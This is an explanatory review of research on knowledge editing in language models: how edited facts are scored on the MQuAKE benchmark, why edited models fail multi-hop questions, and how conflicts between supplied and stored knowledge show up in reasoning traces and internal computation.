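# How edited facts conflict with a language model's internal knowledge and derail multi-step reasoning

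## What a knowledge edit is and why multi-step questions expose it

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts that a large language model uses, without retraining the whole model. A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its continuations resemble a very large body of human writing, and the model learns facts in the process. It can answer who wrote *Hamlet* from the question alone because the link between the play and Shakespeare is stored somewhere in the weights. Researchers call knowledge learned this way parametric knowledge, since the weights are the model's parameters.

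Parametric knowledge goes out of date because the weights stop changing when training ends. A model whose training text stops in 2021 will keep naming Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, even though others have held the office since. Retraining would fix this, but *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a prohibitively expensive way to add new facts. Editing is meant to be cheaper and to change only one fact and whatever depends on it.

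A simple way to check an edit is to ask the model for the new fact directly, such as who the prime minister is. But a user may instead ask who is married to the prime minister, which requires the model to use the new fact as an intermediate step. Models that answer the first question correctly often get the second wrong. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that made this gap clear, and most later work on the problem still uses it.

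### Facts and edits as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). A knowledge edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, which is written $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). The edited fact is the resulting statement, in this case that the head of government of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak. An edited fact need not be true, and researchers often use deliberately false ones, for reasons discussed below.

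*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modifying a fact that the model already encodes from injecting one that it doesn't. Only modification creates a knowledge conflict, because the weights favour the old object $o$ over the edited object $o^*$. The model's output may then cast doubt on the edited fact instead of using it. The arrow notation fits relations with a single object, such as a country's capital, better than relations with many, such as siblings, where adding a new object should leave the existing ones in place.

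### In-context editing and weight editing

In-context editing supplies the edited facts in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. A user can type one or two edits above the question, but thousands go into an edit memory, an external store that a search program called a retriever consults while the model works. In MeLLo, for example, which Zhong and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, the model writes a subquestion and answers it tentatively from parametric knowledge. The retriever then fetches the stored fact closest in meaning to the subquestion, and the model adopts that fact if it contradicts the tentative answer. The cycle repeats until the model reaches a final answer. Because the method doesn't require access to the weights, it works on commercial models behind an interface, and users can remove an edit by deleting a line from the store. However, the method depends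 on the retriever finding the right fact at every step that needs one.

Weight editing changes some of the model's parameters so that it states the new fact without a reminder in the prompt. ROME, a widely used method, first locates a layer that appears to hold the fact, then changes that layer's feedforward network, which several researchers regard as a kind of memory for facts. MEMIT edits a range of layers so that it can change many facts at once. In their tests, Zhong and colleagues used both methods to make the model complete a sentence such as "The capital of [S] is" with the new object. The methods aim to get that sentence right and don't take into account other questions that depend on the fact.

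Cohen and colleagues compared three weight-editing methods with a simple in-context baseline on a benchmark of 5,000 edits and their consequences. The baseline scored best but was still well short of reliable. So it matters whether the new fact is put in the weights or in the prompt, but neither guarantees that the model can reason from it.

### How one edit changes a chain of facts

A multi-hop question needs several facts in sequence, each of which is one hop. "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" takes two: who holds the office, and who that person's spouse is. In general the facts form a chain

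$$C = \langle (s_1, r_1, o_1), (s_2, r_2, o_2), \dots, (s_n, r_n, o_n) \rangle, \qquad s_{i+1} = o_i,$$

in which each object becomes the next subject. The question names $s_1$, and the answer is $o_n$. The entities in between appear nowhere in the question, and the model has to find them.

Suppose now that an edit changes the object at step $k$ from $o_k$ to $o_k^*$. The steps before $k$ stay as they were. The next step starts from a different subject, so it needs a different fact, and so does the one after it:

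$$C^* = \langle (s_1, r_1, o_1), \dots, (s_k, r_k, o_k^*), (o_k^*, r_{k+1}, o_{k+1}^*), \dots, (o_{n-1}^*, r_n, o_n^*) \rangle.$$

An edit doesn't change the list of relations, $R_Q = [r_1, \dots, r_n]$. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* that the list depends on the question $Q$ and not on the set of edits. The list is the question's reasoning plan. To find a prime minister's spouse, one looks up the prime minister and then the spouse, whoever is in office.

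*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (Simon and Ewetz, 2025) treats each relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another, so the answer to a multi-step question is $r_n(\dots r_2(r_1(s_1)))$. An edit changes what one of these functions returns for one input, but it doesn't change which functions are needed or their order. A model that could plan the steps before the edit can therefore, in principle, still plan them afterwards.

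An edit usually changes every answer that depends on the edited fact, but some answers can stay the same. Johnson and Sunak are both British citizens, so the prime minister's country of citizenship is the same before and after that edit. Such questions make poor tests, because a model that still uses the old fact also gets them right.

Cohen and colleagues use the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that must change to keep a model's knowledge consistent with an edit. For example, if an edit changes Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence may change too. Multi-hop questions test the ripple effects that follow a chain of facts. Other ripple effects take different forms, such as when an edit gives someone a new sibling and the model must also treat that person as the sibling's sibling.

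### A worked example

In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) pair the question "What is the capital of the country where American Ninja Warrior originated?" with the edited fact that the capital of the United Kingdom is Angri, actually a town in southern Italy. *American Ninja Warrior* is an American television show, so this edit can affect the answer only if something else has changed the show's country of origin to the United Kingdom. Liu and colleagues quote only the edit to the capital, so the chains below assume the natural companion edit, (American Ninja Warrior, country of origin, United States of America → United Kingdom).

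| Hop | Relation | Before the edits | After the edits | Atomic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | country of origin | American Ninja Warrior → United States of America | American Ninja Warrior → United Kingdom | Which country was American Ninja Warrior created in? |
| 2 | capital | United States of America → Washington, D.C. | United Kingdom → Angri | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? |

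The last column holds atomic questions, which is Liu and colleagues' term for the single-hop questions that edited facts answer. Each one contains $s$ and $r$ but leaves out $o^*$. The wordings follow the templates that Zhong and colleagues wrote for the two relations. Nothing in either question conflicts with what a model learned in training.

The second edit, (United Kingdom, capital, London → Angri), changes a fact that the original reasoning chain doesn't use. That chain leads to Washington, and a model has reason to look up the British capital only if it has applied the first edit. An answer of "Washington, D.C." therefore suggests that the model missed the edit to the show's origin, while "London" suggests that it applied that edit but then relied on parametric knowledge at the second hop.

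### The MQuAKE benchmark

Zhong and colleagues built their test cases from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts about millions of entities as triples. They chose 37 common relations, kept the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia, and sampled chains of two, three or four triples. They used hand-written rules to remove odd chains, such as those that looped, used a relation twice, or had a "capital" triple that didn't start from a country. They then discarded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model they mainly tested, could not recall on its own. They used ChatGPT to turn each remaining chain into three differently worded questions that named only the first entity.

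The larger part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, uses counterfactual edits. The builders changed one or more facts in each chain, sometimes all of them, and replaced each object with another that fits the same relation, such as one city with another. They kept an edit only if it changed the final answer. One question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The original chain goes from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The new chain goes from WALL-E to Watt to the University of Glasgow to Beijing. No edit covers the middle hop, Watt's employer, so the model has to supply it from parametric knowledge while taking the facts on either side from the edits.

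MQuAKE-CF has 9,218 cases. Most experiments use a 3,000-case subset, which Zhong and colleagues repaired in 2024 after edits from different cases turned out to contradict each other.

The other part, MQuAKE-T, uses real updates. Zhong and colleagues compared Wikidata from April 2021 with Wikidata from April 2023. Most of the differences were only changes in how Wikidata recorded a fact (the *Encyclopédie* had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work"), so they kept only six relations in which a difference probably reflected a change in the world. This produced 1,868 cases with one edit each, all about changes of position such as a new head of state. Wang and colleagues count only 96 distinct edits in the whole set.

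Real updates also become less useful as tests over time, because newer models may already have learned the facts in training. Zhong and colleagues left Vicuna-7B, which is newer than GPT-J, out of their tests on real updates because its training had probably covered the new facts, and models trained since are even more likely to have seen them. Counterfactual edits stay useful much longer, since hardly any training text will say that the British capital is in Campania, but they directly contradict what the model learned.

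### Scoring a case

Zhong and colleagues score a method in three ways. The edit-wise success rate is the share of edited facts that the model can state when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of cases in which it can state every single fact in the chain, one at a time. Multi-hop accuracy, the main measure, is the share of cases in which it answers the full question, and it counts a case as correct if any of the three wordings gets the right answer:

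$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} f^*(q) = a^*\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of three questions, $f^*$ the edited model and $a^*$ the new answer.

Single-hop checks mislead because a model can pass them and still fail multi-hop questions. After MEMIT had edited GPT-J, the model stated 96.2% of the edited facts correctly and could state every fact in the chain in 91.3% of cases, but it answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions. Before editing, it answered 40.5%, even though the questions were chosen so that it knew every fact in every chain. The damage from editing is therefore best measured by the fall from 40.5% to 7.0%. Letting the edited model write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer, raised its score only to 11.8%. With a chain of thought, accuracy after ROME edits fell from 37.3% in two-hop cases to 7.7% in four-hop cases.

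In-context editing did better on the same questions but didn't close the gap. MeLLo brought GPT-J to 38.9% accuracy when the memory held one case's edits at a time, and GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model of the period, to 52.1%. For GPT-3.5, the retriever found all the required edits in 88.1% of cases. So in at least 36% of cases, the retriever found every required edit and the final answer was still wrong, an error that better retrieval alone can't fix.

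A model can fail a two-hop question at either hop or when combining the two. To distinguish these failures in GPT-J, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the full question separately, using 240 questions with the edit in the first hop and 359 with it in the second. The position matters because after a first-hop edit the model must recall an unedited fact about an unexpected entity, while a second-hop edit requires it to reach the usual entity and then override the fact it originally learned about it.

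Multi-hop accuracy is based only on the final answer, so it misses errors in the intermediate steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) added hop-wise accuracy, which also requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. It can be computed only when a method writes out its steps in an order that a program can read. The two measures can differ widely. Liu and colleagues tested MeLLo on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, using a 2,002-case version of MQuAKE with one case's edits in memory at a time. MeLLo got the final answer right in 36.57% of cases and the whole path right in 11.30%.

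Wang and colleagues show that an edited model can answer correctly even when its reasoning leaves out an edited fact. Their question asks for the capital of the country where the chief executive of iOS 9's developer holds citizenship. The edits change the developer to NeXT, Steve Jobs's citizenship to South Korean and the capital of South Korea to Chiavari. With one editing method, the model wrote that the developer's chief executive was Steve Jobs, without naming the company, and still answered Chiavari. Multi-hop accuracy gives this case full credit, but hop-wise accuracy gives it none because the edit to the developer never appears in the reasoning.

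## Recognising reasoning that an edited fact has derailed

To find where a model's reasoning went wrong after an edit, we read the trace, which is the text the model wrote on the way to its answer. In the *American Ninja Warrior* question, suppose the model has applied the first edit correctly and the retriever has just supplied the second, that the capital of the United Kingdom is Angri. The model only has to repeat this fact, but in an example from Liu and colleagues, it might instead write "Is Angri the correct capital of the United Kingdom?" This subquestion is on topic, but it isn't a step in the reasoning plan, and answering it brings the model no closer to the final answer.

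### Forms of derailment

Derailment here means that the reasoning starts to deviate when it reaches an edited fact. Wang and colleagues published traces from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that show several forms of derailment.

Sometimes the model stops to check the edit. This happened in one trace for the iOS 9 question, whose edited chain ends in Chiavari, the new capital of South Korea. The trace used PokeMQA, an editing method that works through subquestions as MeLLo does. The model answered four correct subquestions correctly and reached Chiavari. It then generated a question about whether Chiavari is the capital of South Korea, and the trace ends without a final answer.

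The model may also correct the edit. Another question is about the occupation of the chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The edits give that post to Regina Ip, a Hong Kong politician, and change her occupation to basketball player. With PokeMQA, the model got both hops right and then added: "However, the chairperson of Palestine Liberation Organization is actually Mahmoud Abbas". In both PokeMQA traces, the model found the correct answer before it went wrong, so both cases would have been scored as correct if a program had stopped it after the last planned hop.

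A model can also stop reasoning too early. EditCoT, a method that rewrites a finished reasoning chain to fit the edits, started from a four-sentence chain about Abbas that ended in "politician". The rewritten chain had only one sentence, which named Ip as chairperson. Because that sentence doesn't dispute the edit, a search for phrases that express doubt would miss this failure.

Wang and colleagues also report models that continue reasoning along a different route. In an invented example, a model might be given the fact that the British capital is Angri, generate a question about which country Angri is in, get "Italy", and answer "Rome". Each step makes sense on its own, and the only sign of trouble is a relation that wasn't part of the original question.

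### Telling derailment from other failures

A wrong answer after an edit may be unrelated to doubt about the edited fact. The quickest check is whether that fact appears in the reasoning trace at all.

| Failure | Edited fact in the trace | Sign in the nearby steps |
|---|---|---|
| Derailment | Present | The model questions, contradicts or abandons the fact, or turns to a relation outside the plan |
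| Edit skipping | Absent | A fluent subquestion at the wrong level of detail, with an answer from parametric knowledge |
| Failed retrieval | Absent, often with another fact in its place | A suitable subquestion, but an unsuitable search result |
| Plain reasoning error | Present and accepted | A wrong relation, a lost entity or a conclusion that doesn't follow |

Edit skipping is the easiest failure to overlook because the trace reads smoothly. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an edit places Los Angeles in Asia. With PokeMQA, the model generated the subquestion of which state Los Angeles is in. That question is more detailed than the edit, so the edit didn't apply to it, and the model continued with what it had learned in training. A subquestion can also be too broad. The question "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" combines two hops, and the model can answer it without looking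 up an edit to the president.

Failed retrieval can produce a similar trace. To tell the two apart, one can search the edit memory with the atomic question for the missing edit. If the search returns the edited fact, the model's subquestion caused the failure; otherwise, the retriever did.

Some traces contain more than one fault. On the Palestine Liberation Organization question, Wang and colleagues also tried RAE, which retrieves linked facts from a graph. RAE retrieved the fact that Ip was chairperson, but then followed the religion link from Ip to the Catholic Church and never retrieved an occupation. Wang and colleagues class this as a retrieval error. But the model also answered that there was no information about Ip being the chairperson, even though that was the first fact retrieved, so better retrieval might not have been enough.

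*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models can make reasoning mistakes even after using every supplied fact. Distinguishing these mistakes from ones caused by an edit requires a comparison run with the original facts in the store. If the model makes the same mistake in that run, the edit probably isn't the cause.

### Comparing plans before and after editing

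Individual traces show that derailment happens, but not how common it is. An edit leaves a question's reasoning plan unchanged, so to measure the frequency of derailment, Wang and colleagues counted a model's reasoning as deviating if it followed a different list of relations after the edit.

They drew 300 random questions from the repaired 3,000-case version of MQuAKE-CF and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four editing methods: MEMIT, MeLLo, PokeMQA and EditCoT. They split each trace into steps and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, name the relation in each step. This gave one list of relations from before editing, $R_1 = [r_{11}, \dots, r_{1n}]$, and one from after, $R_2 = [r_{21}, \dots, r_{2m}]$. They scored the match as

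$$\text{Similarity}(R_1, R_2) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,m)} \text{Sim}(r_{1i}, r_{2i})}{\max(n,m)}.$$

$\text{Sim}$ compares the meanings of two relations. An embedding model turns each relation into a vector, and $\text{Sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it equals 1 when the wording is identical. Dividing by the longer length penalises both extra and missing steps.

Suppose the plan before editing is [country of origin, capital]. After editing, the model follows the same two relations and then checks the capital again, which gives [country of origin, capital, capital]. The first two pairs match and the third step has no counterpart, so the similarity is $(1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Now suppose the extra step comes in the middle, as in [country of origin, official language, capital]. The formula then compares "capital" with "official language". If their similarity is 0.4,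 the total falls to $(1 + 0.4)/3 \approx 0.47$. An unnecessary step lowers the similarity more when it comes earlier because it shifts later relations out of position.

None of the four methods scored above 0.65, where 1.00 is ideal. MEMIT scored lowest. Methods with more similar plans tended to answer more questions correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that current in-context editing methods disturb the model's planning as well as its facts.

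The direction of this result is more convincing than the exact figure. The study compares the methods with an ideal score rather than a measured baseline, such as the similarity between two unedited runs. Some of the difference may come from GPT-4o-mini naming the same relation in two ways. The original chain can also contain unnecessary steps. EditCoT's four-sentence chain about Abbas went through the Palestinian National Authority, although the question has only two hops. If each sentence counts as one relation, even a perfect two-step chain after editing could score no more than $2/4 = 0.5$.

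### What swapping back the original facts controls for

A drop in performance after editing could come from extra text in the prompt distracting the model. To control for this in MeLLo and PokeMQA, Wang and colleagues also ran each method before "editing", with the original facts in the retrieval store. The model might read that the capital of the United Kingdom is London in one run and Angri in the other. The prompt format and search procedure stay the same, so retrieved text alone can't explain the difference between the runs, and a knowledge conflict is a more likely cause.

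The baseline for MEMIT and EditCoT was an ordinary chain of thought, not this control. MEMIT also alters the weights, so its low score may reflect damage to the model's general ability to reason.

Even with the swap, the conflict may not be the only difference between the two runs, because an edited chain can lead to entities the model knows less well. In the WALL-E question, for example, the model has to recall who employed Andrew Stanton before the edits and who employed James Watt after them. It could accept every edit and still fail at that hop because it doesn't know who employed Watt.

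Retrieval errors also do more harm after editing. When the retriever misses a fact, the model can often supply the original from parametric knowledge, but if the missed fact was edited, that knowledge gives the old answer. A model can therefore follow the right relations and still fill in the wrong entities, so a change in its plan is a better measure of conflict than a fall in accuracy.

### Counting expressions of doubt

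Liu and colleagues tested IRAKE, their method for guiding a model's subquestions with atomic questions, on three models. They counted common expressions of doubt in the output, such as a bracketed "Note:" or a question of the form "Is … correct?". They also recorded recall, here the share of the required edits that the model selected during an initial search.

| Benchmark | Model | Doubts | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
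|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-2002 | Llama 3 8B | 279 | 55.83 | 55.24 |
| MQuAKE-2002 | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 312 | 59.60 | 50.51 |
| MQuAKE-2002 | GPT-4o-mini | 335 | 62.64 | 46.75 |
| MQuAKE-hard | Llama 3 8B | 169 | 44.23 | 40.79 |
| MQuAKE-hard | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 183 | 49.79 | 40.09 |
| MQuAKE-hard | GPT-4o-mini | 194 | 53.87 | 32.13 |

MQuAKE-2002 is the 2,002-case version of the benchmark, and MQuAKE-hard has 429 four-hop cases with an edit at every hop. On both, the models that found more of the edits answered fewer questions correctly and expressed more doubt. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason among several, that some models may be too sceptical of edited facts.

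A comparison of three models can't establish that doubt causes the errors. If accuracy and doubt were unrelated, ranking the models by accuracy would still reverse their ranking by doubt count one time in six. The models also come from different companies and differ in size and training. GPT-4o-mini may just add notes more often than the others, including notes unrelated to an edit. Counting phrases also misses cases where a model drops an edited fact without comment.

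There were also too few expressions of doubt to explain the difference in accuracy. On MQuAKE-2002, GPT-4o-mini expressed doubt 56 more times than Llama 3 8B but got about 170 fewer cases right. Even if every additional doubt had led to a different wrong answer, the doubts would explain only about a third of the gap.

A model that finds more edits can also produce more doubts about them. In the order of the table, the models produced roughly 11, 12 and 12 doubts per hundred required edits selected on MQuAKE-2002, and 22, 21 and 21 on MQuAKE-hard. The less accurate models therefore produced hardly more doubts per edit found, and most of the rise in doubt may come from the rise in recall. A better test would compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without the doubt.

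### Rejection in models that reason at length

Some newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which makes a rejected edit easier to spot. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines editing in models that take both images and text. In one case, the model received a photograph of the UNAM Central Library together with an edited fact that identified the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model recognised the library and rejected the edit, and it then gave the original answer. Huang and colleagues found that in such traces the model typically describes the image, notes that the edit contradicts it, and rejects the edit.

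They separated cases where the image was compatible with the edit from cases where it clearly wasn't, such as when a film poster showed the original title. An answer counted as a success only if it matched the edit and its reasoning relied on the edited fact, as judged by another model. The results below are for in-context editing with a new photograph of the same subject. The prompt always contained the correct edit, so the results don't depend on retrieval.

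| Model | Success, image compatible (%) | Success, image contradicts edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7 | 6.1 |

Vision-R1 is a reasoning model, unlike LLaVA-1.5, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the large fall is specific to models that can actively reason against an edit. But Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as a general model without built-in step-by-step reasoning, followed edits even less often than Vision-R1. Some other difference between LLaVA-1.5 and the two stronger models may therefore matter more than the written reasoning.

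On multi-hop questions with in-context editing, all three models answered from the image rather than the edit in 98.8% to 100% of cases. This included LLaVA-1.5, which had followed nearly every edit on single questions. A model can evidently ignore an edit without writing any text that disputes it.

These rates may not hold for text-only models. The image gives the model direct evidence against the edit, whereas a text-only model can check the edit only against its parametric knowledge.

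Huang and colleagues also show that a common way of scoring edits can hide the rejection completely. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model the target answer one piece at a time and checks whether it predicts the next. The model never writes its own reasoning, so it cannot contradict the edit. Methods that scored near 100% on this test had success rates as low as 0% when the model wrote freely.

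Weight editing caused a different failure, which disrupted the reasoning itself. After fine-tuning and two other methods that train new weights, Vision-R1 never produced its normal format of reasoning followed by an answer. With one of these methods, WISE, 68% of outputs were repetitive or garbled. With in-context editing, 85.5% of outputs kept the format and none were garbled. A broken trace like this indicates damage to the model but doesn't show whether the model treated the edited fact as doubtful.

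Models can also dismiss parts of their input as mistakes when no fact has been edited. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. Some reasoning models treated the changed condition as a typing or translation error. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

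Jang and colleagues scored only the attempts whose early reasoning had registered the new condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 74% of these right with long reasoning switched off and 38% with it on. The setting made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so longer reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. On altered competition mathematics, adding a statement meant to counter this kind of distrust raised Qwen3-32B's score from 33% to at most 45%. These experiments tested unusual instructions rather than edited facts, but they suggest that a model can interpret a statement correctly and still not use it.

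### Whether written doubt reveals the cause

A model may write an objection that fits its answer even if the objection didn't lead to that answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, examined this using eight models and 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and another told the model to answer from its own knowledge.

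In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the two pieces of reasoning in each case. The reasoning was almost as similar when the answers were opposite (0.784 on average) as when they agreed (0.817), while unrelated pairs scored 0.140. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. It accepted this once and rejected it once, but listed the same facts about a comet, astronomy and guitar teaching both times.

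Most of the reasoning, then, repeated the model's internal knowledge of the subject and gave little sign of why the model produced one answer rather than the other. This finding applies less clearly to expressed doubt, because the phrases Jeripity Venkata removed include some of the wording that signals a choice between the answers.

The models' ratings of their own confidence are a more direct measure of doubt, and they were somewhat informative. On questions about obscure subjects, models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the document. Confidence was also slightly higher when the model had known the answer beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, or about 2% of the variation. The link varied between models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it reversed from one prompt to another.

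A model's written judgement of the document nearly always agreed with its answer. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one whose reasoning concluded that the document was wrong. A written rejection is therefore good evidence that the model rejected the fact, though not of why it did.

The study is correlational and covers only questions that need a single fact. In a multi-hop trace, the model also generates its next step from any doubt it has already written, so that doubt could derail the reasoning regardless of what caused it. Deleting the doubting sentence and letting the model continue from that point would test this. If the model then returned to its plan, the sentence itself was helping to derail the reasoning.

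### How small rates of rejection add up

Even occasional doubt matters in a long chain, because the model has to accept every edit along the way. Suppose a question has four edited hops and the model accepts each edit 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts all four is

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561,$$

or about 66%. A model that looks reliable on single edits would fail a third of these questions through rejection alone.

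Independence is a strong assumption, because the model may reject several edits on some questions and none on others. If it accepts 90% of edits at each hop but all its rejections fall in the same cases, it accepts all four edits 90% of the time. If it never rejects more than one edit in the same case, it accepts all four 60% of the time. Real failures do seem to cluster. Feng and colleagues found that an initial failure to use a required fact often led to further ones. The 66% figure is still exact if 90% is the acceptance rate at each hop among cases in which the model has accepted every earlier edit, and this rate is more useful to measure.

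Llama 3 8B answers 40.79% of the four-hop questions in MQuAKE-hard correctly, which is what a model would score if it got each hop right about 80% of the time. The misses include retrieval failures and ordinary mistakes as well as doubt. To answer 90% of these questions correctly, a model would have to get each hop right about 97.4% of the time.

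## Why a model doubts a fact it has been given

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Suppose the prompt states that the capital of the United Kingdom is Angri, and the model has just written "The capital of the United Kingdom is". The model can copy "Angri" from the prompt, which raises the score for that answer, but the association stored in its weights raises the score for "London". If the stored association has a large enough effect, the model gives the old answer or writes something consistent with it, such as a question about whether Angri is correct.

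Most research on knowledge conflict starts from this competition between the supplied text and what the model has stored. The early studies varied the text and the question to find out when each source determines the model's answer.

### Early findings, 2021 to 2024

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, gave the problem its usual definition and measure. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, and asked again. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which a model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

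$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

Their main model was T5, which they trained to answer questions from passages. After training on one question set, it rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. After training on a set of news questions, it gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Many of its other answers matched neither name, so the conflict also made the model less stable. The memorization ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

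Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, traced part of this resistance to poorly constructed passages. Swapping one name for another can produce a sentence in which London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. When they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer, most models accepted that answer. On questions about single facts, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when two such passages were the only evidence. It rose to 43.0% and 65.4% when one passage supported the false answer and the other supported the model's original answer. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4's ratio reached about 80%.

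*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the answer in a document was from the truth. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. It accepted a document that gave the correct 30 mg, and also one that gave 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg it went back to 20 mg. Across 1,294 questions, models adopted a value less often the further it was from the truth, and less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Still, when the model was right and the document wrong, Claude Opus took the document's answer 31% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 63% of the time.

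Every model in these results has since been replaced several times, but the results do suggest why a model might doubt MQuAKE-CF edits. The benchmark uses well-known entities, about which models have strong stored associations, and the new objects in its edits are often absurd. An edit memory also returns a bare sentence, with no passage to make it credible.

### What later studies changed

Newer models follow a single supplied text almost regardless of how certain they are of the old answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the text 97% to 100% of the time on facts they held with low certainty and 94% to 99% of the time on facts held with high certainty. The prompts in this condition did not encourage the models to use their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, treats certainty as the main predictor of how a conflict ends, and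 tested prompts that varied in how much they encouraged the model to use its own knowledge. Both could be right if a strong stored association matters mostly once something has activated it.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared recent commercial and open models on several datasets. On all but one dataset, the models usually adopted the supplied answer, and most often they followed the conflicting document without noting any conflict. GPT and Claude models kept their stored answer most often. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user. Every model was more likely to keep its stored answer when it flagged a conflict, although this association doesn't show that flagging caused the choice.

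Current models rarely express open doubt about a single fact they have been given. A theory of derailment has to explain why a model that would repeat "Angri" when asked directly may still reject it halfway through a chain of reasoning.

### Copying and recall inside the model

Several studies have looked for the two sources in the model's internal computation. A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a running vector for each position in the text. Each layer $l$ adds two things to it:

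$$\mathbf{x}^l = \mathbf{x}^{l-1} + \mathbf{a}^l + \mathbf{m}^l.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^l$ comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and $\mathbf{m}^l$ comes from the feedforward network, which methods such as ROME edit. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits. Researchers can apply the same conversion after any layer to see which token has the highest logit at that depth.

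Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, did this with 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, favoured the copied word in 96% of cases. For each attention or feedforward block they computed

$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}} = \text{BlockLogit}(t_{\text{cofa}}) - \text{BlockLogit}(t_{\text{fact}}),$$

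the support that the block adds for the counterfactual token minus the support it adds for the true one. The copied word pulled ahead after the fifth of twelve layers, and attention blocks contributed more to its lead than feedforward blocks did.

The most active heads all attended to the counterfactual word, including those that favoured the true answer. The latter worked mainly by lowering the score of the false answer, "Google", and did little to raise the score of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues could therefore strengthen recall of the true fact by making a few heads attend more to the false word. In this small model, at least, the true fact wins largely because attention heads suppress the false word.

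Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, although the prompts were meant to cover facts the model already got right. After they filtered the prompts, the main results held for GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. The results held much less well for Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the model whose derailed traces appear in the previous section. Its heads were far less specialised. One contributed heavily to the counterfactual word, while several shared the support for the true one.

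Wording also mattered, since the counterfactual word's score fell markedly when Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). Much of the 96% may therefore reflect a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way, largely regardless of the instruction to redefine. Changing the heads that Ortu and colleagues identified also failed on subjects rare in the original data. Dotsinski and colleagues also tried edits from MQuAKE, but GPT-2 small reproduced so few of the facts that only 228 of 8,346 prompts passed the filters.

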